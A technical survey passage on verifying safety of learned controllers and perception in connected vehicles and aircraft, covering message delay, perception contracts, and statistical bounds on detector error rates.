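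No real controller fits either assumption exactly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that most systems run at a nominally fixed frequency with small fluctuations, and leaves variable frequencies to future work. The deviations can be larger in a ROS 2 system, because a busy executor can drop timer firings. The cruise control proof assumes 50 decisions exactly 0.1 seconds apart, so it needs a separate proof that the executor runs the controller on time.

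A weaker condition may be enough where an occasional missed run is unavoidable. *SAW* (2020) is a tool for weakly-hard systems, which may miss at most m of any K consecutive deadlines. If each of 50 decisions can happen or fail, there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, but only about two million if at most one in any five consecutive decisions can fail. That is still too many to analyse one by one, but the limit also rules out the long gaps that do the most harm. A proof about the executor or the radio would have to establish the limit, and no such limit exists for a radio that an attacker can jam.

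### Old data in the loop

Delay can make the two-neuron follower unstable. Suppose the network receives the gap as it was three seconds ago, and the follower has been 1 metre too far back for some time. The follower closes in by half a metre each second and reaches the desired gap after two seconds, but the network still receives the old deviation of 1 metre, so the follower keeps closing in. After five seconds it is 1.25 metres too close. It then drops back, overshoots again, and after 12 seconds is 1.5 metres too far away. The swings continue to grow. With data up to two seconds old, they would die out.

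Every decision in this run is correct for the input the network received. A proof about the network alone would therefore remain valid even as the gap became increasingly unstable.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, found conditions under which no constant delay can destabilise a system with a neural controller. They bound the network's output between two fixed multiples of its input. Their theorem applies to linear systems whose states never become negative. It requires that past values never push any state downwards when the controller is replaced by the lower multiple, and that the system without delay returns to its resting point when the controller is replaced by the upper one.

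Their example has three states and is unstable without the controller. They trained a network to imitate a conventional controller and calculated that, for inputs between 0 and 4.5, its output is −k times its input, with k between 2.44 and 3. When the three states are equal, each follows the equation

ds/dt = −5 s(t) + (9 − 3k) s(t − τ),

where τ is the delay. The factor in front of the old value lies between 0 and 1.68, while the current value damps itself with a factor of 5. The old value is always too weak to overcome that damping, however old it is. The first condition holds with nothing to spare, since it would fail for any k above 3.

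The check took about 0.00005 seconds. A more general method, which Montazeri and Siami adapted for comparison, took 2.22 seconds for one choice of delay and time step and could not certify the other choice. It also has to run again for every new delay.

The theorem does not apply to a car that regulates its gap. A gap that is too large does not shrink by itself, so the controller has to supply all of the correction. In the two-neuron example, the old value pushes the deviation down with nothing to damp it, which violates the first condition. Any network would violate this condition because the problem comes from the task. Car following therefore needs a limit on message age. The theorem also requires each delay to stay constant and does not cover missing inputs, whereas radio delays vary from message to message.

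### Including delay and loss in the model

A more flexible approach is to make the age of the data part of the state. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) applies it to a robot whose controller runs on a remote computer and does not account for the delay. A counter records the age of the robot's latest command. At each step, the counter increases by one if no newer command arrives and drops if one does. A lost message adds another step of waiting, so the same counter covers both delay and loss. The counter has an upper limit, and the model assigns a probability to each change.

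*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) uses a similar idea for conventional linear controllers. It adds past states and commands to the model to represent a constant delay, treats each packet loss as an independent random event, and calculates the probability that the system stays safe. The test case is an electrical circuit.

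Both results depend on probabilities that have to be measured. *Novel Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robust Decision Making of CAV under Delays* (2024) argues that accurate models of vehicle radio are often infeasible, because delay and loss change with traffic, speed and weather. Losses also tend to come in bursts when a lorry blocks the line of sight, which a model that assumes independent random losses does not represent.

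The alternative is to allow every delay up to a limit, without assigning probabilities. For cruise control with a limit of 0.3 seconds, a reachability tool would have to include the leader's last three reported positions and speeds in the state, which adds six numbers. If each report can be one, two or three periods old, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of delays over 50 decisions. The tool could avoid checking each sequence separately by bounding the network's output over all three reports at once, but the looser bounds would make the computed set of reachable states grow faster. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes inputs of varying age or missing inputs.

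Such a proof has existed for conventional controllers for a decade. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (Rodrigues da Silva and Lin, 2016) proved that a vehicle is never at fault in a collision as long as its control signals stay within a safe envelope, even with lost packets and any delay up to a known maximum. The guarantee does not depend on how the controller picks a signal within the envelope, so it should also hold for a learned controller that never leaves the envelope.

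*A Safety-Guaranteed Framework for Neural-Network-Based Planners in Connected Vehicles under Communication Disturbance* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division of labour to a left turn across oncoming traffic. It embeds an arbitrary neural planner in a larger planner that keeps the whole system safe, so the guarantee requires no proof about the network.

Developers can also train or extend a controller to cope with delay, but this gives them experimental results instead of a proof of safety. In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (2024), a graph neural network steers a team of robots that exchange messages. In experiments, the robots avoided collisions when communication was perfect. When messages were delayed, adding a component that predicts the current state from old messages made the robots significantly safer. The theory behind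 the controller defines the conditions a function must satisfy to guarantee safety, but training a network to approximate such a function does not prove that the network satisfies those conditions everywhere.

### A decision program with explicit rules

For comparison, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verifies decision software that contains no learned parts. The program decides when a vehicle joins or leaves a platoon, and is written in Gwendolen, a language built around beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored fact, such as "the leader has agreed", which the program adds when a message or sensor reading arrives. Each plan has a guard, a list of beliefs and goals that must be present before the plan can run. The guard on the plan for changing lane, for instance, includes the belief that the leader has agreed.

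A model checker explored the program with every combination of incoming messages and sensor facts. It proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. It also proved liveness properties, such as that a vehicle that receives the agreement eventually starts the lane change. The model checker ran on the same code that controls the vehicles in simulation. Checking a single vehicle's program took around 12 hours.

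The checker was too slow for a whole platoon and could not handle clocks, so Kamali and colleagues replaced each program with a timed automaton that represents only its inputs and outputs. UPPAAL checked a leader and three other vehicles in under 3 seconds. It proved that a vehicle receives agreement to join only after the vehicle behind the new space has made room, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand, so the timing results are less firmly tied to the code than the results of checking the code itself.

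The proofs cover how the program acts on a vehicle's beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If a forged message adds the leader's agreement to the beliefs, the program starts the lane change without violating the proved property. The proofs also exclude the software that controls speed and steering, and a human driver performs the lane change.

The most important omission for a connected vehicle is the reaction to late messages. The design called for two more procedures, one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay and one to dissolve it if the delay persisted. Including them increased the number of states so much that the checker could not verify any property, so the team left them out. Explicit rules can therefore still require a lot of computation to verify, but they let an engineer state each property in terms that appear in the code and trace a violation back to a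 particular plan.

### Learned planners and end-to-end models

A learned planner has no guard that checks for the leader's agreement. The weights may encode that condition, but nobody can locate it, so every property has to refer to the planner's inputs and outputs. *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls the formal analysis of neural planners very challenging. *Safety-driven Interactive Planning for Neural Network-based Lane Changing* (2022) states that verification tools scale poorly to complex scenarios and often give overly cautious results. Its planner uses one network for motion along the road and another for motion across it, and lets the car attempt a lane change only if a safe way out exists.

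The tools have improved since 2022, but the size limits in ARCH-COMP 2026 remain far below what a planner in traffic needs. Describing ten surrounding vehicles by two position coordinates, a speed and a heading each takes 40 inputs, while the benchmarks have at most 12. The cruise control network has only about 1,800 parameters, and a closed-loop tool has to bound the network again in every control period.

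Requirements for an end-to-end model are easier to specify in the closed loop. A requirement such as "the distance never falls below 52 metres" refers to the positions of cars, so nobody has to define a pedestrian or a lane marking in pixels. The difficulty is instead in the second step of the analysis, which requires the set of camera images that can arise from a set of positions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports proofs of two closed-loop safety properties for an image-based network, so camera input does not rule out such a proof.

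No comparable proof appears to exist for an end-to-end driving model. Models that write out their reasoning before they output a command would be harder still to verify, because each generated word becomes an input for the next one. A bound on the command would have to cover every text the model could produce for any image in the set. Writing the text also takes time, so the command is based on older data.

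An engineer can prove a result for a network of any size if the proof doesn't depend on the network's decisions. Suppose hand-written code limits the acceleration command to at most 2 m/s². A reachability tool can then allow for every command up to that limit in each period, without analysing the network. In the cruise control benchmark, the worst case is a follower that accelerates at the limit while the leader brakes. Under the benchmark's equations, the distance requirement still holds for just under 4 seconds. After that, whether it holds depends on the network's commands.

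## Replacing the perception network with a bound on its error

If engineers cannot specify the images a camera could record, they can treat the camera and the perception network as one unit that takes in the true state of the road and outputs an estimate of it. For example, the true gap might be 30 metres and the estimate 31. The proof then needs only a limit on how far the estimate can be from the truth.

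### Splitting the proof in two

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines two statements about a requirement P and a condition A:

1. The controller and the vehicle satisfy P in every run in which perception satisfies A.
2. The camera and the perception network satisfy A.

If both statements are true, the whole system satisfies P. Statement 1 involves only hand-written software and equations of motion, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. Statement 2 contains everything hard to model, including the weather. Tightening A makes statement 1 easier to prove and statement 2 harder.

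Take the follower from the delay example, which in each second closes half of the deviation from its desired gap. Let x be the true deviation in metres and y the estimate that perception supplies. One second later the deviation is x − y/2. If the follower starts within 5 metres of the desired gap, it stays within 5 metres as long as every estimate satisfies

2x − 10 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 10.

When the gap is exactly right, the estimate may be wrong by 10 metres in either direction. When the follower is 5 metres too far back, the estimate may be 15 metres too high but only 5 metres too low. An estimate that is too high makes the follower close in faster, which moves it towards the correct gap.

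This condition is the weakest assumption, meaning that it rules out only estimates that would make the system unsafe. A single error limit for all states would be simpler, but it would have to be 5 metres, the smallest margin in any state, and would therefore reject some safe perception systems.

### Deriving the assumption from the controller

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this calculation for an aircraft that taxis along a painted centre line. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

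In the simplest version, the model has three distance zones and three angle zones, which gives nine possible estimates. The middle distance zone reaches 2.7 metres to each side of the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues first confirmed that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct. They then removed the camera and the network from the model and allowed any of the nine estimates at any moment, however wrong. Many runs of this model violate the safety requirement. Their algorithm works backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids the estimates that cause it. These restrictions form an assumption about perception, and they proved that the whole system is safe exactly when perception satisfies it.

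The controller and aircraft model in the paper lead to these limits:

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Middle zone, heading straight | All | 9 |
| Middle zone, turned to one side | All except turning further | 6 |
| Edge zone, heading straight | All except turning towards the edge | 6 |
| Edge zone, turned towards the edge | Only turning back | 3 |

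The network's estimate can be wrong as long as it leads to a safe command. For example, an aircraft that is in the right-hand edge zone and turned to the right must turn left. The correct estimate produces a left turn, but so do the wrong estimates "right-hand zone, heading straight" and "middle zone, turned right". The team's industry partner uses such conditions to work out requirements for the network.

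These conditions refer to the true position, which is not available to the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generated a version that refers only to the sequence of estimates, so that a runtime monitor can check it. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 distance zones, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and took about 82 seconds to generate on a laptop.

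The monitor does not need the true position because the model aircraft starts on the line and responds to each command in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the estimates. A real aircraft in a crosswind would gradually drift from this calculated position, and the monitor would not detect the difference.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of statement 2 infeasible, and their measurements show that TaxiNet does not always satisfy the assumption. They ran it on 11,108 images and used its error rates to build a model that treats errors in distance and angle as independent. With the rates they list, an aircraft in the right-hand edge zone and turned to the right gets a fully correct estimate 31% of the time and one of the three acceptable estimates 74% of the time. In the other 26%, the next command would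 take it off the taxiway or past 35 degrees. The monitor can stop the aircraft before that happens, but the probability that it has to do so approaches 1 as the run gets longer. A more accurate version of the network only slowed this increase.

### Fitting a contract to recorded errors

The taxiing assumption takes no account of the errors a particular network tends to make. A perception contract does, because engineers fit it to recorded estimates. For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

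- **Conformance:** in every state and every lighting or weather condition that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle is safe if perception returns any value in M(x).

A wider M(x) makes conformance more likely but correctness harder to prove.

The contract has to hold in every state the vehicle can reach, and those states depend on the estimates, so the definition seems circular. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Refining Perception Contracts* that an engineer can start with a rough answer, fitting the contract over a region certain to contain every reachable state and then using it to prove that the vehicle stays within a much smaller one.

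*Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) applies the idea to a car that uses a network called LaneNet to estimate its position in the lane, and to a farm robot that follows rows of corn. Mitra and colleagues explain that the method searches, among contracts under which the vehicle is safe, for the one that contains the most recorded estimates. Tools such as CBMC, which checks C programs, can then verify the contract together with the controller's code. The safety proof therefore succeeds by design, but it remains uncertain how many of the network's estimates the contract contains. Hsieh measured how this share varies with the lighting, the road surface and the type of plant.

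**Automated landing.** Li and colleagues also used contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. Their main example is a prototype that lands an aircraft by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The tests ran in simulation but used the prototype's actual perception code.

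The method repeats these steps:

1. Sample aircraft positions and lighting conditions, run the perception code on them, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
2. Compute the reachable set of the aircraft if perception returns any value the contract permits.
3. If the set stays inside the corridor, report the contract and the remaining lighting conditions.
4. If part of the set leaves the corridor, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove lighting conditions in which estimates were far from the truth, and start again.
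5. If at some moment the whole set is outside the corridor, report a counterexample.

Li and colleagues used the same method on a drone that flies through a series of gates, with a different perception system.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Ambient light, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
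| Simulations in the remaining conditions | All 30 safe | All 20 safe |
| Simulations in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

For the drone, the remaining conditions are those close to clear air and bright light. The result for the landing system is less obvious, and an engineer could not have reproduced it by just ruling out poor light. Many of the removed conditions have ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1 is normal. But the method also removed a range of almost normal light with the sun 14 to 23 degrees from the runway's direction, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. Perception was reliable with the sun at the same angle and ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim light.

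For another set of starting positions, the method found no contract. It instead returned a counterexample, a group of positions and lighting conditions under which all 30 simulated landings left the corridor.

The theorem behind this method requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but 7.6% of the sampled estimates for the landing system fell outside it. The proof therefore applies only to a hypothetical perception system that always satisfies the contract. In 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of the estimates conformed, which leaves about 14 violations per landing of roughly 1,000 estimates. All 30 aircraft stayed in the corridor, but one left the reachable set that the tool had computed. Isolated violations may do little harm, but several in a row could push an aircraft far off course, and the percentage does not distinguish between the two.

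### Correcting the estimate while driving

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a car on the road knows only the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the preimage M⁻¹(y), the set of all true states that could have produced the estimate y. The car acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. If the estimated gap is 40 metres and the preimage runs from 34 to 43, the car brakes as it would for 34. Mitra and colleagues had already described the idea in their survey.

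Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the preimage always contains the true state and the controller is safe with perfect perception. The proof also requires that states can be ranked by risk, so that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for the gap, since a car that brakes hard enough for a 34-metre gap also brakes hard enough for a 43-metre one. It is more doubtful for steering, where a command that keeps a car near the left edge in its lane could steer a car near the right edge out of it.

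They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. The car used LaneNet to detect the lane and YOLO to detect the vehicle ahead. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the networks. In the other 45, which had deliberately severe weather, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

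The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Those 33 took on average 2.8% longer to complete than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by crawling or stopping. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the preimage, so the theorem did not apply.

The controller made a large difference:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Unsafe with correction |
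|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 0 |

All three controllers received estimates from the same networks, with the same correction applied. A contract adequate for one controller may therefore be inadequate for another, and a carmaker that replaces its steering software has to repeat the analysis even if perception stays the same.

Miao and colleagues built the preimage with another neural network, which returns a range of possible states instead of a single one. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. On data not used in training, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction therefore depends on a learned component that also makes errors, and there is again no specification from which to derive a bound on them by hand.

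The contract studies by Hsieh, Li and Miao all come from one research group at the University of Illinois, and their published tests ran mainly in simulation. Simulators provide the true state directly, but engineers need additional instruments to measure it on a road.

### A distance error in the lane-change protocol

The lane-change protocol of Fan and colleagues tolerates any packet loss but assumes exact distances. In its simplest case, a car changes lane without exchanging messages if the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane are each at least 150 metres away.

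Suppose a perception contract guarantees that a measured distance never exceeds the true distance by more than e. The engineer then raises both thresholds from 150 metres to 150 + e. If R measures at least 150 + e, the true distance is at least

(150 + e) − e = 150 metres,

so the condition in the original theorem holds and the proof for this case applies without further changes. Measurements that are too short can't cause R to apply the case wrongly. With e = 5 metres, R needs an opening of 310 metres between the two other cars instead of 300. The cases that involve slowing down need more work, because the measured distances also determine how long the cars slow down.

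A contract whose error bound depends on the distance can allow a lower threshold. Suppose a camera overestimates distances by up to 10% and can see for 400 metres. A single error bound for the whole range would have to be 40 metres, which raises the threshold to 190 metres. With the contract "measured distance ≤ 1.1 × true distance", a threshold of 165 metres is enough.

None of this helps if the network misses a car completely. If R recognises no car ahead or behind in the target lane, the protocol sets the distance in that direction to infinity. This is sensible when the lane is empty, but the protocol also assigns an infinite distance to an undetected follower 80 metres behind, and infinity is more than 150 + e for every finite e. Only an infinite threshold would protect R, and then R would never change lane.

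A bound on distance errors applies only to cars that the network has detected, so the contract would need a different kind of statement, such as "the network reports every car within 150 metres". The landing and lane-keeping studies largely avoid the problem of missed detections because the runway or lane is always there and the network only has to locate it. Cruise control does face this problem, and Miao and colleagues show an example in bad weather where YOLO does not detect the vehicle ahead.

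One way to repair the protocol is to change R's default from infinity to the distance up to which its sensors have confirmed that the lane is clear. In fog this might be 60 metres, and R would stay in its lane. A finite e is then sufficient again, but it has to bound the error in the confirmed distance, which also comes from perception. A sensor that reports clear road where a dark car is standing would cause the same accident.

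Radio messages could also reveal the missing car, since every car on these highways has a radio. Using them as an additional check can prevent some accidents. But an empty lane and a lost packet both leave R without a message, so a proof that relied on these messages would hold under every pattern of packet loss only if R waited whenever it received no message.

### Messages and perception in the same proof

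Hsieh also developed a method for systems in which vehicles perceive, move and coordinate by exchanging messages. The method separates the written software, including the communication, from an environment that contains the sensors, the learned perception and the physical vehicle. Both parts must preserve the same invariant.

| What has to be true | How Hsieh establishes it |
|---|---|
| The software preserves the invariant in every run that the communication model allows | Formal proof |
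| The assumed environment preserves the invariant | Formal proof or reachability analysis |
| The invariant implies safety | Formal proof |
| The real environment behaves as assumed | Sampling and simulation |

Hsieh applied this method to air traffic control for drones and small fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft use asynchronous messages, which can arrive after varying delays, to coordinate operation volumes, the blocks of airspace that each aircraft reserves for a period of time. If no two aircraft ever hold overlapping volumes and each stays inside its own, they cannot collide. The protocol has to prevent overlaps, and message delays can affect whether it does. Hsieh checked that each aircraft's motion keeps it inside its volume with a reachability tool that works from simulated flights.

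This separation would also suit a connected car, with a stretch of lane in place of a block of airspace. Suppose a protocol guarantees that only one car at a time may use a stretch, and a perception contract guarantees that a car's estimate of its own position is within e metres of the truth. The car then has to plan its path at least e metres inside the stretch's boundaries. Neither proof depends on the details of the other, so replacing the radio protocol or the perception network would leave the other's proof valid, provided a new network does not increase e.

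Hsieh's air-traffic assumptions are about how aircraft move. Learned perception appears in the lane-keeping and corn-row studies, and in a study of drones that use cameras to fly in formation. None of these studies covers a car that both negotiates by radio and perceives through a neural network. In every study, the evidence that the real environment matches the assumed one comes from tests.

### Modelling the camera

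Some researchers try to replace those tests with a proof by modeling the camera. If the model gives the image for every position, a verification tool can trace how each position leads to an image, then an estimate, then the next command. Mitra and colleagues describe several attempts.

NNLander-VeriF, a tool for camera-guided landing, represents the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole, as a neural network. It connects this network to the one under test. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, so the usual tools can analyse it. The camera model includes the runway's dimensions, so a different runway requires a new camera model.

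A more flexible method builds a three-dimensional scene from triangles and calculates what the camera records from any position. A camera has a limited number of pixels, so many neighbouring positions produce the same image. The method groups these positions and passes each distinct image through the network once. It has proved safety, and found violations, for a vehicle on artificial roads with up to 800 triangle edges, although the largest took about an hour. A later version that handles many images together is substantially faster. Păsăreanu and colleagues object that such a proof covers only one scene and one camera, while their assumption applies to any camera in any conditions. However, they do not prove that the network satisfies this assumption.

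Katz and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on real examples to turn a position into a plausible image of the view from there. They connected the generator to the network that controls a taxiing aircraft, which again gives one network with only a few inputs. The continuous-time proofs for an image-based controller mentioned in the previous section build on this method. Another extension joins several control periods into one large network, which reduces the excess that would otherwise build up in the reachable set from period to period.

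These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, a limit they share with the competition benchmark that uses generated vehicle pictures. Katz and colleagues respond to this limit by measuring recall, which is how much of the range of plausible images the generator covers. Recall would be low, for example, if the generator produced only images of dry asphalt at noon.

This is a partial answer. Recall is estimated from a sample of images, so whether results for generated images hold for real ones still has to be tested, as with a perception contract. Recall also measures how well images match, whereas safety depends on the network's output. Small changes in pixel values altered the outputs of the traffic-sign networks in the verification competition, so a generated image could look almost identical to a real one and still lead to a different command.

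Another method, tested on a small racing car, limits how much has to be learned. It starts with an exact model of what the sensor would measure under ideal conditions and learns only the noise from real data. A generative model is accurate enough for ordinary noise such as image blur. For lidar beams that reflect off a surface and never return, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict which parts of a measurement are affected. The proof still depends on the accuracy of the noise model, and the researchers plan to add a statistical bound on the model's error.

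## Bounding perception errors from test data

A proof that uses a perception contract assumes that the network's errors stay within the contract, and the evidence for that assumption comes from tests. Tests can support a statistical upper bound on the error rate, which holds with stated confidence if the test data resemble operating conditions, but they cannot show that the network never makes an error.

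### How many clean samples a bound needs

Suppose a detector has an unknown error rate p and makes no errors on n independent test images. The chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a perception model makes no errors on 3,000 test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.1%. One error raises the bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean an average of 36 errors an hour.

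The same calculation works for whole drives. Statistical model checking runs a model many times with random variations and counts how often a property holds. In *Statistical Model Checking of Cooperative Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bernardeschi, Lettieri and Rossi applied it to a simulated platoon of four vehicles without learned perception. From 368 runs per property, they concluded with 95% confidence that the vehicles avoid overlapping in at least 99% of runs. The 3/n rule would require only about 300 runs without an overlap. The figure of 368 is consistent with a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

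Simulated runs can be made independent, but neighbouring camera frames are correlated. A network that misses a grey van in one frame will probably miss it a tenth of a second later, because the two images are almost the same. Suppose the 3,000 clean frames come from five minutes of driving past 20 vehicles, and the network detects each vehicle either in every frame where it appears or in none. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit is 14% instead of 0.1%.

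Dependence between errors also affects how much harm they do. If 36 errors are spread over an hour, the car usually detects the obstacle again in the next frame. If all 36 occur in a row, the car misses the obstacle for 3.6 seconds and covers 108 metres at 30 m/s.

An engineer can bound the risk of a whole trip without assuming that frames are independent, because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the error probabilities of all frames. But at 0.1% per frame, this sum reaches 100% after 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds. To keep it below 1% for an hour, the rate per frame would have to be below 3 in 10 million, which takes almost 11 million error-free independent samples to establish. The sum also treats every error as a failure, though many have no effect on the driving, so a more useful calculation has to include what the car does after each error.

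### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

A confusion matrix counts how often a detector reports each class of object for each true class. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray) uses such matrices to model a car approaching a crosswalk. The car must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. The scene stays the same, and the car knows where the crosswalk is.

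Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the probability of each report. The controller uses each report to choose the car's next position and speed, so the probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of the reports that cause that move. This produces a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on every step. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can calculate the probability that the chain satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

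For real error rates, Badithela and colleagues ran PointPillars, a lidar detector, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving. Their counts for pedestrians give these rates:

| Distance | Labelled pedestrians | Reported as a pedestrian | Reported as another object | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 63.6% | 1.9% | 34.5% |
| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 66.2% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
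| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 62.3% | 2.8% | 34.9% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 60.2% | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Suppose a car looks for a pedestrian once between 21 and 30 metres away and once between 11 and 20 metres away, and can stop if it recognises the pedestrian at least once. It fails to recognise the pedestrian 37.7% of the time on the first look and 33.8% on the second. A Markov chain multiplies these rates to give a 12.7% chance of failing both times, which assumes that the two failures are independent. If the same pedestrians are hard to recognise at both distances, the chance could be as high as 33.8%.

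Counting every pedestrian separately can also be too strict, because a planner that stops for a group does not need to know how many people are in it. Badithela and colleagues therefore built matrices for statements such as "there is a pedestrian", which gave higher probabilities of correct behaviour. But the detector can then be counted as correct for detecting a person far to one side, even if it missed someone on the crosswalk. To avoid this, they divided the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car, which gave results between those of the other two methods.

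They also derived a requirement on the detector from a requirement on the car. In one example, for the car to behave correctly in front of a pedestrian 89% of the time at the shortest distance, the detector had to recognise about 96% of pedestrians. With PointPillars, the calculated probabilities were far below the 99.9999% or more that such applications often require. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to using only lidar and not tracking objects from one scan to the next.

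### Intervals instead of single rates

The rates in the matrix are estimates, and the true rates may be worse. A Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for this by including every rate reasonably consistent with the observed count. If the samples are independent, the interval contains the true rate with at least the stated probability. For the two looks in the example, the 95% intervals for the miss rates are about 36.6% to 38.9% and 32.8% to 34.8%. The chance of missing the pedestrian twice is then between 12.0% and 13.5%.

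These intervals are probably too narrow. Each nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and is labeled twice a second, so the same pedestrian can appear in 40 scans. If there were only a fortieth as many independent samples, the range would widen to roughly 8% to 19%.

An interval Markov decision process gives each transition an interval instead of a single probability. It can also leave some choices open, such as where the car is within a ten-metre stretch. The model checker calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour over all these choices and all transition probabilities within the intervals. This lower bound is a formal guarantee about the model, and whether it applies to the car depends on whether the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

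All the intervals must be right at the same time. With 20 distance ranges and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may have only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. If n test samples in a range show no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that range rises from 3/n to about 6/n.

### The YOLO11 braking study

Dividing the road into ranges causes another error, because detection rates also change within a range. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, illustrate this with an artificial detector whose detection rate at x metres is

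1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

Between 30 and 40 metres, the rate falls from 62% to 38%. A large sample would give a narrow interval around the average of 50%, which would be wrong at both ends of the range. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a curve of this type to the data and widen the interval on both sides by the change in the curve across the range, here about 24 percentage points. With ranges 1 metre wide, the change is 2.5 points, but each range contains fewer samples.

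The method was tested in CARLA on a car approaching a stationary Toyota Prius. A version of the YOLO11 network checked each frame for the Prius. If it detected the Prius, the controller set braking to none, light or full according to speed and distance. If it did not, the car did not brake in that step. The safety property required the car to stay more than 5 metres from the Prius.

The detection data consisted of 181,000 samples from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 metres away. The team then ran the braking system another 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash rate, or 30% to 38% for the rate of safe runs.

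| Model of the detector | Did its bounds contain the simulated safety interval? |
|---|---|
| Single estimated rates | Never |
| Confidence intervals only | Only with narrow distance ranges |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | Not with narrow distance ranges |
| Confidence intervals plus widening | With every range width tested |

The full method passed every test, but its bounds became looser as the ranges got wider. The paper plots the CARLA bounds without listing their values. The single-rate model's failure matters because Badithela and colleagues proposed that method. A model checker can calculate an exact probability from such a model and still give the wrong answer for the car.

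The theorem behind the full method assumes that the true detection rate never changes more within a range than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their studies but leave studying it theoretically to future work. The CARLA results give some reason to doubt it, since intervals based on the curve alone sometimes missed the true result.

The intervals also treat the samples within a range as independent. Each run produced about 362 samples of the same red car, or roughly nine in every 5 metres. If those nine usually agree, the 4,300 samples in a 5-metre range amount to closer to 500 independent trials. The study checked the bounds at only one starting distance and speed in one simulated scene, so it does not show whether they would hold for other obstacles or in other weather.

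### What "safe with probability p at confidence c" asserts

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine two tasks. They verify an interval model built from data, then use new data to validate it, which means estimating whether it also describes the system in another environment. Their guarantee for the original environment has one probability inside another:

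Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ p ] ≥ c.

The inner probability, p, is taken over random runs in the environment where the data came from, and the outer probability, c, is taken over repeated collections of the data. With p = 99% and c = 95%, the method produces a false claim in at most 5% of repeated studies. When the claim is true, at most one run in 100 is unsafe on average.

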